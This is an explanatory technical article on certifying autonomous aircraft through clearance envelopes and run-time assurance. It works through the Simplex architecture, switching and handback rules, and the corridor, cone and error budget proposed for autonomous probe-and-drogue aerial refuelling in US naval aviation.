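# Clearance envelopes for autonomous aircraft: where unpredictable behaviour is allowed and how control reverts at the edge

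## Flight clearance, unpredictable behaviour and the switch to a fallback

A clearance envelope is a bounded set of positions, states or conditions within which an aircraft's software may behave in ways that nobody can predict exactly. When the aircraft is about to cross the boundary, a monitor transfers control from that software to a simpler behaviour that engineers know and have tested. The main candidates for such an envelope are learned functions (perception, decision or control functions produced by training, such as neural networks) and adaptive controllers, which change their own parameters during flight.

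The term comes from United States naval aviation. Donald Costello and Huan Xu proposed the envelope in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* (2023) as a way to certify an uncrewed aircraft that refuels from a tanker without human control or supervision. Costello is a Navy test pilot who teaches at the Naval Academy, and Xu is an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland. Their proposal combines two things that already existed: the flight clearance, a military document specifying what an aircraft may do, and run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor supervises an untrusted function during operation and overrides it when necessary.

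### What a flight clearance permits

A flight clearance is an airworthiness authority's formal permission to fly an aircraft, or to use one of its functions, within stated limits. For the US Navy and Marine Corps, the authority is the commander of the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). NAVAIR's airworthiness manual (2016) delegates the daily work to one office, which alone may issue clearances. Technical experts assess the aircraft and identify the risks, and an official of the appropriate rank accepts or rejects those risks. The clearance then sets operating limits for one configuration. Under the manual, any change to the configuration or the operation, including a software change, needs a new or revised clearance. On that reading, a retrained neural network is a new configuration even if the hardware is unchanged.

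An interim flight clearance covers an aircraft that is in a non-standard configuration or has no permanent clearance yet, and it expires on a stated date or when a stated condition occurs. Test programmes depend on interim clearances. A permanent flight clearance covers routine fleet use and takes the form of the manuals that crews fly by. The difference matters for autonomy because an interim clearance can rely on special precautions, such as a restricted test location or a human ready to take over, not all of which can be kept in routine use.

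Navy and Marine Corps uncrewed aircraft of any size need a flight clearance, a rule repeated in NAVAIR's *AIRWorks* (2023), a briefing for units that want to fly small drones. Under the 2016 manual, a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft that an operator can taxi needs the clearance from low-speed taxi onwards. The Air Force counterpart is the military flight release. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2020), one engineering authority issues the release if a modification complies with the military airworthiness handbook, but a different authority has to approve it if the modification does not meet every section.

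The Navy's MQ-25A Stingray, an uncrewed carrier aircraft that will refuel other aircraft, is at the start of this process. DVIDS's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026), a US military news release, describes its first flight, which lasted about two hours on 25 April 2026. Navy and Boeing pilots controlled the aircraft from a ground station, and the test team will widen its flight envelope step by step. Under NAVAIR's manual, a first test flight needs an interim clearance.

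### Where test evidence runs out

The usual way to clear an aircraft for flight is to characterise it, which means testing it in all the relevant conditions and recording what it does. Costello and Xu see two obstacles to clearing autonomous behaviour, which they define as responses to situations that nobody explicitly programmed. The existing standards are all written for aircraft that a human operates or supervises, and testing all the conditions would take too much time and money.

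Sampling each of a function's ten inputs at ten values gives ten billion combinations, which would take about 317 years to test at one per second. A camera image has far more than ten inputs. Testing by flight hours is no easier. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives commercial aviation's figure for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

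Conventional flight controls also face too many conditions to test individually, but engineers can certify them because they know the equations that govern their behaviour. If an autopilot behaves well at 200 knots and at 210, the equations give good reason to expect the same at 205, so engineers can test a modest grid of points and infer the behaviour between them. A neural network with millions of parameters gives much weaker grounds for that inference.

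Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that the usual scores for neural networks also give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. These scores measure a model's accuracy, the variety of its test inputs and the share of its neurons that the tests activate. Information can be lost or change meaning at each step from sensor to perception to plan to action. Mathematical proof would be better evidence, but they point out that proof methods scale badly to large networks.

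Costello and Xu propose showing instead that the aircraft will not leave the box while it is behaving unpredictably. For refuelling, the box combines a corridor behind the tanker with a cone that narrows towards the fuel coupling. The claim rests on the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can keep simple enough to test by traditional methods.

However, a box defined by position only prevents the aircraft from being in the wrong position. Costello and Xu list emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion as cases that need evaluation before any fleet clearance. They offer no flight-test data, and when they wrote, the Navy had no standards for certifying autonomous functions. They report that flight-clearance experts from the Defense Department, NASA and industry considered the approach a likely way to clear a limited envelope, which gives it some support,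 though only as expert opinion about a plan.

### Ideal and functional determinism

Costello and Xu call a vehicle's behaviour deterministic if the vehicle behaves in a known way under known conditions. They call it non-deterministic if nobody can determine its exact course from the input conditions. These definitions work well enough, but they can confuse software developers because "deterministic" has another meaning in computing.

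Engineers usually freeze a neural network after training, so that its parameters stop changing. A frozen network is a long, fixed calculation that always gives the same output for the same input. It is therefore deterministic, but a certifying official can still correctly object that nobody knows what it will do next.

Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007) distinguish two kinds of determinism in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*. A system is *ideally* deterministic if exactly repeated inputs and initial conditions give exactly repeated outputs. It is *functionally* deterministic if the outputs repeat when the inputs and initial conditions repeat as closely as an observer can measure.

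A drone can be unpredictable to an observer even if its rules contain no randomness. For example, a drone might turn right if the relative heading to an obstacle is zero degrees or more, and left otherwise. If it meets one obstacle at +0.01° and then another at −0.01°, it turns right and then left. An observer who can measure headings only to within 1° sees the same situation twice and can't predict which way the drone will turn. In a simulation run four times with slight noise in the starting positions, several vehicles converged on one point using a popular collision-avoidance method. The four starts looked identical, but the vehicles took drastically different paths around one another.

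A frozen neural network is therefore ideally deterministic, but it may still be functionally non-deterministic if its output changes sharply within the range of the measurement error. An adaptive controller's parameters depend on the flight so far, so it can respond differently to the same gust at the same airspeed later in the flight. It can also count as ideally deterministic if an engineer treats its current parameters as part of the initial conditions, but this doesn't help other pilots predict its behaviour, because they can't see the parameters. A planner that draws fresh random samples is not even ideally deterministic.

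Costello and Xu's definition is in effect the functional one, and it is the right one for certification. A test team can set up a condition only as accurately as its instruments allow. A functionally non-deterministic system can pass a test point one day and fail what looks like the same point the next, so its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

Predictability also matters for the safety of other aircraft. Neidhoefer and colleagues describe two aircraft meeting head-on at the same altitude. Aviation rules require both pilots to turn right. If each picked a side at random, they would stay on a collision course half the time. Confining unpredictable behaviour to a defined region protects nearby aircraft as well as the autonomous one, provided nearby pilots know where the region is.

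### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance repeats a short cycle, typically many times a second:

1. The untrusted function proposes a command, for instance a turn rate.
2. The monitor takes the measured state of the aircraft and checks whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe if the command went ahead.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command on unaltered.
4. If it could not, the switch drops the command and sends the fallback's command instead. This transfer is the reversion.
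5. While the fallback flies the aircraft, the monitor checks on each cycle whether the conditions for handing control back hold.

The cycle does not depend on how the untrusted function works. Hobbs and colleagues give an example where the untrusted function was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected an imminent ground collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

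Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but the proof of safety makes no assumption about the untrusted function. This is useful in practice because the proof doesn't get harder as that function grows more complicated, and engineers don't have to redo it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it.

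A fallback is also safe only in some situations. The requirements for Auto GCAS prohibit the automatic pull-up during aerial refuelling. A hard climb that is safe above a desert would be dangerous a few metres behind a tanker.

### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement goes back to Simplex, a software architecture for control systems from the 1990s and early 2000s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to twenty years earlier and notes that machine-learned controllers have made it more relevant. Simplex has an untrusted complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module that chooses between them. (ASTM F3269, the industry standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft, calls the safety controller a recovery function.)

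According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original aim was to stop faults in controller software from pushing a physical system past its safety limits. The paper also describes a way to decide which controller should run. A state is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system safe from then on. Before each control interval, the decision module checks whether the system would still be in a recoverable state after the complex controller ran for that interval. The complex controller runs only if it would; otherwise the safety controller runs and, by definition, keeps the system in recoverable states. A system that starts in a recoverable state is therefore in one at the end of every interval, for as long as it runs.

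The argument holds only if the safety controller and the decision module themselves run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three components run on one computer and it hangs, the proof no longer applies. Bad data can also invalidate it. Auto GCAS includes separate integrity checks because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft inverted and pull towards the ground.

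Recent research still uses Simplex. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 scheme for systems that contain large language and vision models has a Simplex arrangement as its bottom layer, which acts while the system is running.

### Switching and blending

Simplex switches: at any moment exactly one controller is in charge. The obvious alternative is to fade from one to the other. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, write the blended command as

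u(x) = (1 − σ(x)) · C_HP(x) + σ(x) · C_HA(x)

where x is the state, C_HP is the command from the high-performance (untrusted) controller, C_HA is the command from the high-assurance controller (the fallback), and σ(x) is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the boundary.

Blending gives smoother commands, which are easier on actuators and passengers, but the average of two sensible commands may not be sensible. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, the neural network commands a left turn at 10° per second, and the fallback commands a right turn at 10° per second. At σ = 0.5 the aircraft flies straight at the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues name this kind of cancellation as one reason blended systems are hard to certify. Another is that the combination can settle into an equilibrium that neither controller has alone. A designer who wants a proof for every state may also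 have to bring in the fallback earlier than safety requires, which loses some of the performance the untrusted controller was meant to provide.

With a switch, an engineer can analyse the fallback by itself. Costello and Xu's reversion is a switch in this sense: the receiver aircraft is either guiding itself autonomously or returning to a known position. (Control barrier functions offer another option, computing the smallest correction to a command that keeps the system inside its limits.)

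### Safe sets, recoverable sets and braking distance

A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit at this instant. This is a weak property, as Hobbs and colleagues show with the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is certain to crash.

A *safe set* is a set of admissible states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. Which states qualify depends on the controller. The *recoverable set* contains all states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, so it is the largest safe set for that fallback. A clearance envelope has to fit inside the recoverable set. An authority may draw the envelope smaller for any reason, but if it draws the envelope larger, in some states the monitor will revert to a fallback that can no longer keep the system safe.

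The *switching condition* is the test that triggers reversion. The switch must happen before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because computers work in discrete steps and actuators lag. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of one time step, and to switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

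A vehicle approaching a limit line shows how the pieces fit. It moves at speed v, the fallback brakes at a constant rate a, and a delay t passes between the monitor's check and the start of braking. During the delay the vehicle covers v·t. Braking to a stop takes a further v²/(2a). With d as the distance to the limit, the monitor should switch when

d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + margin

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 1 m/s², the aircraft travels 0.4 m during the delay and 2.0 m while braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at least 2.4 m from the edge, plus any safety margin.

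| Case | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Switch at (before margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, 0.2 s delay, 1 m/s² braking | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.40 m |
| Delay doubles to 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 2.00 m | 2.80 m |
| Speed doubles to 4 m/s | 0.80 m | 8.00 m | 8.80 m |
| Braking halves to 0.5 m/s² | 0.40 m | 4.00 m | 4.40 m |
| Vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² during the 0.2 s delay | 0.42 m | 2.42 m | 2.84 m |

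Doubling the delay adds 0.4 m to the switching distance. If nobody notices the longer delay and the monitor still switches at 2.4 m, braking starts 1.6 m from the limit, and the vehicle crosses the limit at about 0.9 m/s and stops 0.4 m beyond it. The guarantee fails because the assumed delay was wrong, even though the monitor, the switch and the fallback all work as designed. The delay also matters more when the brakes are stronger. With braking of 5 m/s², the original switching distance is only 0.8 m, and doubling the delay increases it by half.

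The formula assumes constant speed during the delay, but the untrusted function is still in control then, so a proof that makes no assumptions about that function has to allow for acceleration. As the last row of the table shows, accelerating for those 0.2 seconds adds slightly more distance than doubling the delay would. The margin has to cover this worst case as well as sensor error, and each addition to the margin shrinks the region in which the untrusted function can operate.

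An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so a safe fallback is one that brings it into a pattern it can hold indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues mention loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft and stable orbits for spacecraft. Engineers can work out the recoverable set before flight and store it, or have the onboard computer simulate the fallback's path on every cycle. A stored set is quick to check but tends to be smaller than the true one, because engineers have to use cautious approximations for complicated aircraft. Live simulation copes better with a changing environment, but it needs more computing and its predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Jäger and colleagues (2026) try a compromise, certifying regions for several fallbacks in advance and assembling the relevant one during operation. On a path-tracking ground robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at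 most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

Pilots notice when an overly cautious fallback takes control unnecessarily. The designers of Auto GCAS had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, they derived a rule that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a collision. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

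### Handing control back

Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if it returns control as soon as the switching condition stops being true. In the braking example, such a design goes wrong almost immediately. The 0.2-second delay is a worst case, so suppose braking starts at once. After 0.1 seconds the vehicle has slowed to 1.9 m/s and is 2.205 m from the limit. The switching distance at that speed is 2.185 m, so the condition has cleared and the monitor returns control. The untrusted function then speeds the vehicle up again, and a moment later the monitor takes control back. This repeated switching, which engineers call chatter, wears out actuators and makes the vehicle's behaviour hard for others to follow.

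The solution is to make the test for returning control stricter than the test for taking it. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, while other systems stay in fallback until a human resets them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum dwell time, returning control only if both the predicted next state lies in the safe region and a fixed period has passed since the reversion.

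*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a rule that delays the return of control from the fallback until the system is far enough from the edge of its safe region. Let h(x) be a quantity that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and let η be the length of a time step. Control returns only if h(x) is at least m·η times the current rate at which h is changing, so that at this rate the system would need at least m steps to reach the edge. A second check requires the state to be far enough from its operating limits to stay within them for m steps. With m well above 1, another reversion soon after the handback is unlikely but still possible. A rule based on the fastest possible rate of change would prevent it, but might leave the fallback in control for too long.

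The two papers disagree about how much the return condition matters. The 2022 paper uses a rule of thumb because, it argues, the condition has no effect on safety. Jäger and colleagues warn in 2025 that rapid alternation between two controllers can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable alone. The 2022 argument holds within its model, because if the switching condition is sound, every reversion starts from a recoverable state, however hasty the last handback was. But the proof doesn't cover effects that the model leaves out, which could include alternation overheating an actuator or shaking a flexible wing. For an aircraft, the return rule should probably be verified before flight.

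A strict return rule also affects the choice of fallback. In the braking example, immediate braking stops the vehicle 0.4 m from the limit. If the rule requires a full metre of clearance, a fallback that only stops the vehicle will never satisfy it, and the vehicle will stay there until somebody intervenes. The fallback therefore has to move the vehicle back from the limit. Costello and Xu's fallback does this by reducing the receiver's airspeed and returning it to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the tanker's refuelling basket, where the next attempt starts.

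## Aerial refuelling behind a Navy tanker

The unpredictable part of the task begins 5 to 20 feet behind the tanker's basket, at the same point where a failed attempt ends. Conventional software can bring the receiving aircraft that far. Over the last few feet, a neural network estimates the basket's position from a camera image, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Costello and Xu chose this short task because officials hesitate to certify an aircraft that is autonomous from take-off to landing. They hope that approving one behaviour first will make officials more comfortable with autonomy.

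### Probe and drogue

The US Air Force refuels its aircraft through a rigid boom, which an operator on the tanker steers into the receiving aircraft. The Navy uses the NATO standard method, called probe and drogue. The tanker trails a hose that ends in a basket (the drogue) with a coupler in the middle. The receiver flies its probe into the coupler until it latches, then pushes the drogue about 10 feet forward, and fuel begins to flow. Nobody on the tanker steers the hose, so the receiver does all the aiming.

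According to Costello and Xu, the probe tip has to meet the centre of the coupler with less than 4 inches (10 cm) of error. With a larger error, the tip may hit the basket and will probably fail to connect. Turbulence moves the basket, and so does the bow wave of air that the receiver's nose pushes ahead of it. *Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration Phase I Flight-Test Results*, by Dibley, Allen and Nabaa, lists dented skin panels, damaged air-data sensors and cracked canopies among the harm that drogues have done to piloted aircraft.

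### The demonstrations of 2006, 2007 and 2015

Their paper reports tests that NASA flew for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and includes the kind of flight data that the later Navy proposal lacks. NASA used an F/A-18 fighter as a stand-in for an uncrewed aircraft. A pilot flew it into position behind a Boeing 707 tanker and handed control to the automated system. Satellite and inertial navigation on both aircraft, connected by a data link, gave their relative position. A cockpit camera fed a commercial video tracker that followed the drogue. On the last flight, on 30 August 2006, the system captured the drogue on two of six attempts and backed away on the other four.

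Performance improved within a year. SpaceWar's *DARPA Completes Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration* (2007) reports ten further flights by August 2007. According to DefenceTalk, the best of several control techniques made all 18 of its attempted connections, in level flight and varying turbulence. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A technique that works only 85% of the time would still make 18 connections out of 18 in about one of every twenty such trials, and quoting the best of several techniques somewhat inflates the figure.

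The Navy's X-47B, an uncrewed demonstrator, first engaged a drogue on 15 April 2015, according to AINonline's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015). A week later it took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a 707 tanker, which NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* describes as the first in-flight refuelling of an uncrewed aircraft.

Both programmes flew under interim clearances, with many special precautions and a human either in the loop (the system needs the person's input) or on the loop (the person watches and can intervene). DARPA's *Autonomous High-altitude Refueling* reports that the 2007 demonstration was not fully automated, because a pilot on board set the conditions and monitored safety. The flights showed that an automated aircraft can make the connection, but not how the Navy could let one do so routinely, under a permanent clearance and with nobody watching.

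### The June 2021 summit

*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a two-day online summit on that question, held in June 2021. Airworthiness specialists from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration met engineers from four aircraft companies and academics from three universities. Government certifiers usually deal with one company at a time. The summit used a generic receiver aircraft, rather than any manufacturer's own, so that competitors could speak freely in the same meeting.

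The group agreed on the following sequence:

1. A three-dimensional keep-out zone surrounds the tanker. A deterministic monitor checks throughout the operation that the receiver stays out of it.
2. Conventional software brings the receiver to the pre-contact position using differential GPS, a form of satellite navigation that gives precise relative positions.
3. Steering switches to the neural network's estimate of where the drogue is, and the aircraft moves the probe tip into the coupler. It may do this only inside a defined volume behind the tanker, the "corridor of autonomy".
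4. After contact, steering returns to differential GPS. The receiver pushes the drogue forward, takes its fuel and backs out to the pre-contact position.

The network steers the aircraft only briefly. The NASA aircraft closed on the drogue at 1.5 feet per second. At that speed, an approach takes about 13 seconds from 20 feet and about 3 seconds from 5 feet.

Costello and Adams also recommend limiting the network's learning to development until engineers have confidence in it, so the first version to fly would be frozen. They still class its behaviour as non-deterministic, which fits the functional sense of the word.

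Summit participants assumed that no human would be in or on the loop, yet the same paper lists human supervision among the remaining tasks, as extra protection against unpredictable behaviour. Other defence plans also keep a person involved. The Defense Standardization Program Journal describes an operator who approves each move from one refuelling position to the next. *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022), a Navy commander's plan for testing a refuelling network, calls for an operator to confirm that the system has found the right objects before it tries to connect. An operator's approval would catch a gross mistake at the start but would do little about a problem that develops in the last three seconds, so the monitor has to work whether or not an operator is involved.

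### The corridor and the cone

Costello and Adams give no dimensions for the corridor, but Costello and Xu do in their 2023 paper, an update of their September 2022 article in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association. Their tanker is an F/A-18 with a refuelling pod under its centreline. The pod trails 43 feet of hose, and they take the drogue's normal position to be 42 feet behind the pod and 5 feet below it, although this varies with the tanker's airspeed. The corridor is a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet, apparently centred on that position, extending 10 feet forward and 10 feet back.

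The corridor's width looks reasonable. Its 60-inch radius leaves the drogue 44 inches to move, after subtracting 12 inches for half the width of a 24-inch drogue and 4 inches for the navigation error that Costello and Xu assume. (Lyon gives the Navy drogue's diameter as 27 inches, which would leave 42.5 inches.) In the NASA tests, the bow wave pushed the drogue at most a little over 2 feet from its average position, so a corridor this wide would have contained it.

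The corridor contains a second boundary, which Costello and Xu call the "cone of happiness". The probe tip has to stay inside this cone, which starts at the edge of the 8-inch-wide coupler and widens towards the receiver. Pilots already accept far more misalignment at 10 feet from the coupler than at 5 inches. The cone moves with the drogue, while the corridor is fixed relative to the tanker.

Costello and Adams use the corridor to limit where the aircraft may go while it behaves autonomously, whereas Costello and Xu use it to limit what the vision system may accept as a drogue. If the network reports a drogue outside the cylinder, perhaps because it has misidentified one of the tanker's exhaust nozzles, the system ignores the report. The cone then limits the aircraft's movement.

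The cylinder's published dimensions suit the vision system better than they suit the aircraft. A receiver waiting 15 feet behind the drogue is outside the cylinder. This is harmless if only the drogue has to be inside, but if the cylinder limits the aircraft's movement, the receiver starts outside its own envelope. To take fuel, the receiver pushes the drogue 10 feet forward to the front end of the cylinder, which leaves no room for overshoot.

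Height can also be a problem, because as a receiver pushes the drogue forward, the hose shortens and the best position for the receiver rises. NASA's pilot climbed to follow it when flying by hand, but Dibley and colleagues found that the automated system didn't and ended up 5.5 to 8.5 feet too low. On that tanker, the right place to take fuel was outside a 5-foot cylinder centred on the free drogue. The F/A-18's hose drops only 5 feet over 42 feet, so if it hangs roughly straight, a 10-foot push should raise the drogue by about 1.2 feet, which would keep it inside a cylinder of that size. An authority that wanted to use the corridor behind a different tanker would have to work out the corridor's shape again.

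### What happens at the edge

As the receiver closes on the drogue, the monitor in Costello and Xu's design uses the aircraft's current state and a projection of its future state to compare the probe tip's present and predicted positions with the envelope. If the probe starts to drift to the right, for example, and its predicted position is outside the envelope, the aircraft reverts by slowing down and dropping back to the pre-contact position to try again.

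When the NASA system registered a miss, it retreated by cutting the throttle and holding its sideways and vertical commands at their last values. The designers expected a missed drogue to swing widely and didn't want the aircraft to chase it. They also judged that backing straight out would put the least stress on a probe that had touched the drogue.

A probe tip just outside the cone comes back inside as the aircraft retreats in a straight line, because the cone widens towards the rear. If the cone's sides are at 10° to its centreline, a tip 2 inches outside is inside again after retreating about 11 inches, provided the drogue stays still.

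But an aircraft can't reverse immediately. On the first two attempts in 2006, the probe kept moving forward until it was 12 and 15 inches inside the drogue, then backed out. The second time, the drogue centred itself on the probe during the overshoot, so the attempt would have succeeded under a looser rule. Dibley and colleagues defend the strict rule because a false miss only requires another attempt, whereas a false capture would drive the aircraft forward against a drogue it hasn't caught.

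Costello and Xu leave the cone's dimensions to flight test, but the NASA results give some idea of how wide it would have to be. From about 8 feet out, the bow wave moved the drogue about 1 foot up and 0.5 to 1 foot to the right relative to the probe, and the controller corrected most of this in the last few feet. If both movements peak together, the probe is 13 to 17 inches off the centreline. The table gives the cone's radius for three possible angles.

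| Angle of the side to the centreline | Radius 1 ft behind the coupler | Radius at 4 ft | Radius at 8 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5.0 in | 8.2 in | 12.4 in |
| 10° | 6.1 in | 12.5 in | 20.9 in |
| 15° | 7.2 in | 16.9 in | 29.7 in |

In a typical NASA approach, a 5° cone would have triggered a reversion almost as soon as the bow wave reached the drogue. A 10° cone would have contained an offset of 13 to 17 inches at 8 feet, but not at 4 feet.

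NASA's rule ignored sideways error until the probe reached a set point near the drogue, then required the probe to be within 9.3 inches of the centreline. That limit is more than twice the 4 inches in Costello and Xu's paper. The project pilot had estimated that it would give a 90% success rate if the probe had little sideways or vertical speed. On the sixth attempt, the drogue briefly moved more than 9.3 inches from the probe's line, but the controller caught up and made the connection. A narrow cone could have cut short that attempt, one of the day's two successes, but a wide cone lets the probe get close to the rim of the basket before the system responds. Flight testers will have to set the cone's size for a particular aircraft and controller, because a controller that follows the drogue more quickly would allow a narrower cone.

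### Measuring distance with a camera

*Development Life Cycle for Using a DNN* (Clement, Mottino and Costello, 2024) reports that the Office of Naval Research and NAVAIR have started a programme to develop an autonomous refuelling system. Much of the published work concerns the camera and the neural network.

By 2023, researchers at the Naval Academy had mounted a camera at the base of a refuelling probe and trained a network to find a drogue of the type used in the fleet. The network estimated the drogue's position relative to the probe tip, and a motion-capture system measured the true position. The team judged the errors small enough for an aircraft to steer by the estimates. The network also recognised the drogue outside the laboratory, against backgrounds like those of a real mission. However, the experiment involved no real aircraft, so the errors never fed back into an aircraft's motion.

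*A Deep Neural Network Approach for Drogue Detection Using Laboratory-Chroma Key Images* (Miller, Mccormick and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector trained on pictures of refuelling equipment in front of a green screen. Developers can replace the green background with sky, sea or cloud, which is much cheaper than photographing a drogue in flight. The detector may still do badly against backgrounds that developers didn't include.

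The University of Maryland's *Aircraft May Refuel Themselves* describes a 2026 experiment in which Ryan Lowe, Violet Mwaffo and Costello used one camera and YOLO11m, an object-detection network, to estimate the distance between aircraft components. Motion-capture cameras again supplied the true distances. The average error was near zero between 5 and 17 feet and stayed under 10 inches out to 45 feet.

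These results are encouraging for such a simple sensor, but a monitor needs the largest likely error, which an average can hide. If an estimate is 6 inches too long in one image and 6 inches too short in the next, the average error is zero. The figures also cover errors in distance, whereas the 4-inch tolerance is for sideways error. They start at 5 feet, and if that is measured from the probe tip, they leave out the last three seconds before contact, when the cone is narrowest and the receiver's nose is disturbing the drogue.

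### An error budget

An error budget lists the uncertainties in a task and compares them with the tolerance. The navigation figures below come from the NASA tests, where the typical error (one standard deviation) was 0.35 feet vertically and 0.3 feet sideways. The distance errors come from Maryland.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Tolerance at the coupler | 4 in |
| Satellite and inertial navigation, vertical | 4.2 in (one standard deviation) |
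| Satellite and inertial navigation, sideways | 3.6 in (one standard deviation) |
| Differential GPS error assumed in the 2023 proposal | 4 in |
| Camera distance error, 5 to 17 ft | near zero on average |
| Camera distance error, out to 45 ft | under 10 in |
| Drogue displacement by the bow wave | up to about 26 in |
| Forward travel at 1.5 ft/s | 1.8 in for each 0.1 s of delay |

The navigation error alone is about as large as the whole tolerance. If the vertical and sideways errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an aircraft steering by this navigation alone would put its probe within 4 inches of the centre about 41% of the time, even if the drogue were exactly where it should be. The bow wave can also move the drogue by six times the tolerance. The aircraft therefore needs a camera for the final approach.

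The camera's distance error matters less than its size suggests. At 1.5 feet per second, a 10-inch error changes the expected moment of contact by just over half a second. It changes the permitted radius of a 10° cone by less than 2 inches. At 45 feet, the aircraft also has plenty of time to improve the estimate.

The navigation error is more serious for the monitor. An authority would probably want a margin of at least three standard deviations, which is 12.6 inches vertically. The corridor's 60-inch radius has ample room for that, and an authority can enlarge the keep-out zone as needed. But a 10° cone narrows to a 12.6-inch radius about 4 feet from the coupler. Any closer, a monitor that relied on satellite navigation couldn't confirm with that margin that even a perfectly centred probe was inside the cone. At the NASA closing speed, that is the last 2.7 seconds of the approach.

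The F/A-18's research computer could return control to the aircraft's standard flight controls automatically or at the pilot's command. The transfer took one second, during which the aircraft moved 18 inches closer to the coupler. If the transfer started when the probe was less than 18 inches from the coupler, the probe would reach it before the transfer finished.

### Whether the monitor is independent

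A safety proof can ignore the untrusted function only if the monitor gets its information from another source. In this proposal, the monitor may depend on that function for its information.

The difficulty is greatest for the cone. To check whether the probe is inside it, the monitor needs the drogue's actual position, and computer vision is the only source Costello and Xu name for that. Suppose the network places the drogue a foot to the right of where it really is. The aircraft and the calculated cone both move a foot to the right, so the probe appears to be well inside the cone and the monitor does not trigger a reversion. The corridor would reject a drogue reported far from its normal position, but not a one-foot error near the middle.

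Costello and Adams include a check on the data going into and out of the network. It would test, for example, whether values are in the expected range and changing at a believable rate. This would catch a drogue that seemed to jump 6 feet between two images, but it would miss a steady error of one foot.

Satellite navigation creates a similar problem. Differential GPS positions the receiving aircraft for its approach, defines the corridor and gives the monitor the distance to the tanker. If the relative position is wrong by 3 feet, the receiving aircraft waits in the wrong place, the monitor measures no deviation, and the fallback returns the aircraft to the same wrong place.

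The neural network plays no part in enforcing the keep-out zone, so if it makes a mistake about the drogue, the aircraft still shouldn't collide with the tanker. The proposal therefore protects fairly well against the worst accident, as long as the satellite navigation works, but much less well against hitting the drogue. Drogues have cracked canopies, so an authority would have to judge that risk separately.

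A possible remedy is a monitor with its own sensor. GPS World's *Innovation Seeing the Light* describes a single-camera system that checks for dangerously large errors in precise relative navigation, with aerial refuelling as one application. For Navy use, the monitor's camera and software would have to be separate from those that steer the aircraft, because otherwise a single fault could still affect both.

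The Navy also wants refuelling to work without GPS. The University of Maryland gives this as a reason for its camera research, since satellite signals and radio links may be unavailable or unreliable. *Real-Time Automated Aerial Refueling with Stereo Vision*, by Anderson, Miller and colleagues, addresses the same problem with two cameras, for operations in or near combat areas. A camera can replace GPS for steering, but the corridor, the keep-out zone and the return to pre-contact also depend on knowing the tanker's relative position. If they all rely on the steering camera, the monitor loses whatever independence it had from the steering system.

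### The evidence before a fleet clearance

The NASA flights only partly support the Navy proposal. All four retreats on the final flight were safe, but four successes are too few to establish reliability. A retreat procedure that failed half the time would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of working four times in a row. The flights also used an older video tracker, not the neural networks the Navy is now testing, and a pilot was ready to take over.

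Lyon's test plan for the neural network starts with mathematical analysis of how small changes to an image affect the network, followed by simulator and laboratory tests. The network then flies on a crewed F/A-18 and finally on the MQ-25, which acts as the receiver in this plan. Lyon accepts that nobody can test such a network exhaustively. Navy pilots learning to refuel must complete six engagements by day and six by night, but twelve engagements would reveal much less about a network, which may not carry a skill over to new conditions as a trained person does.

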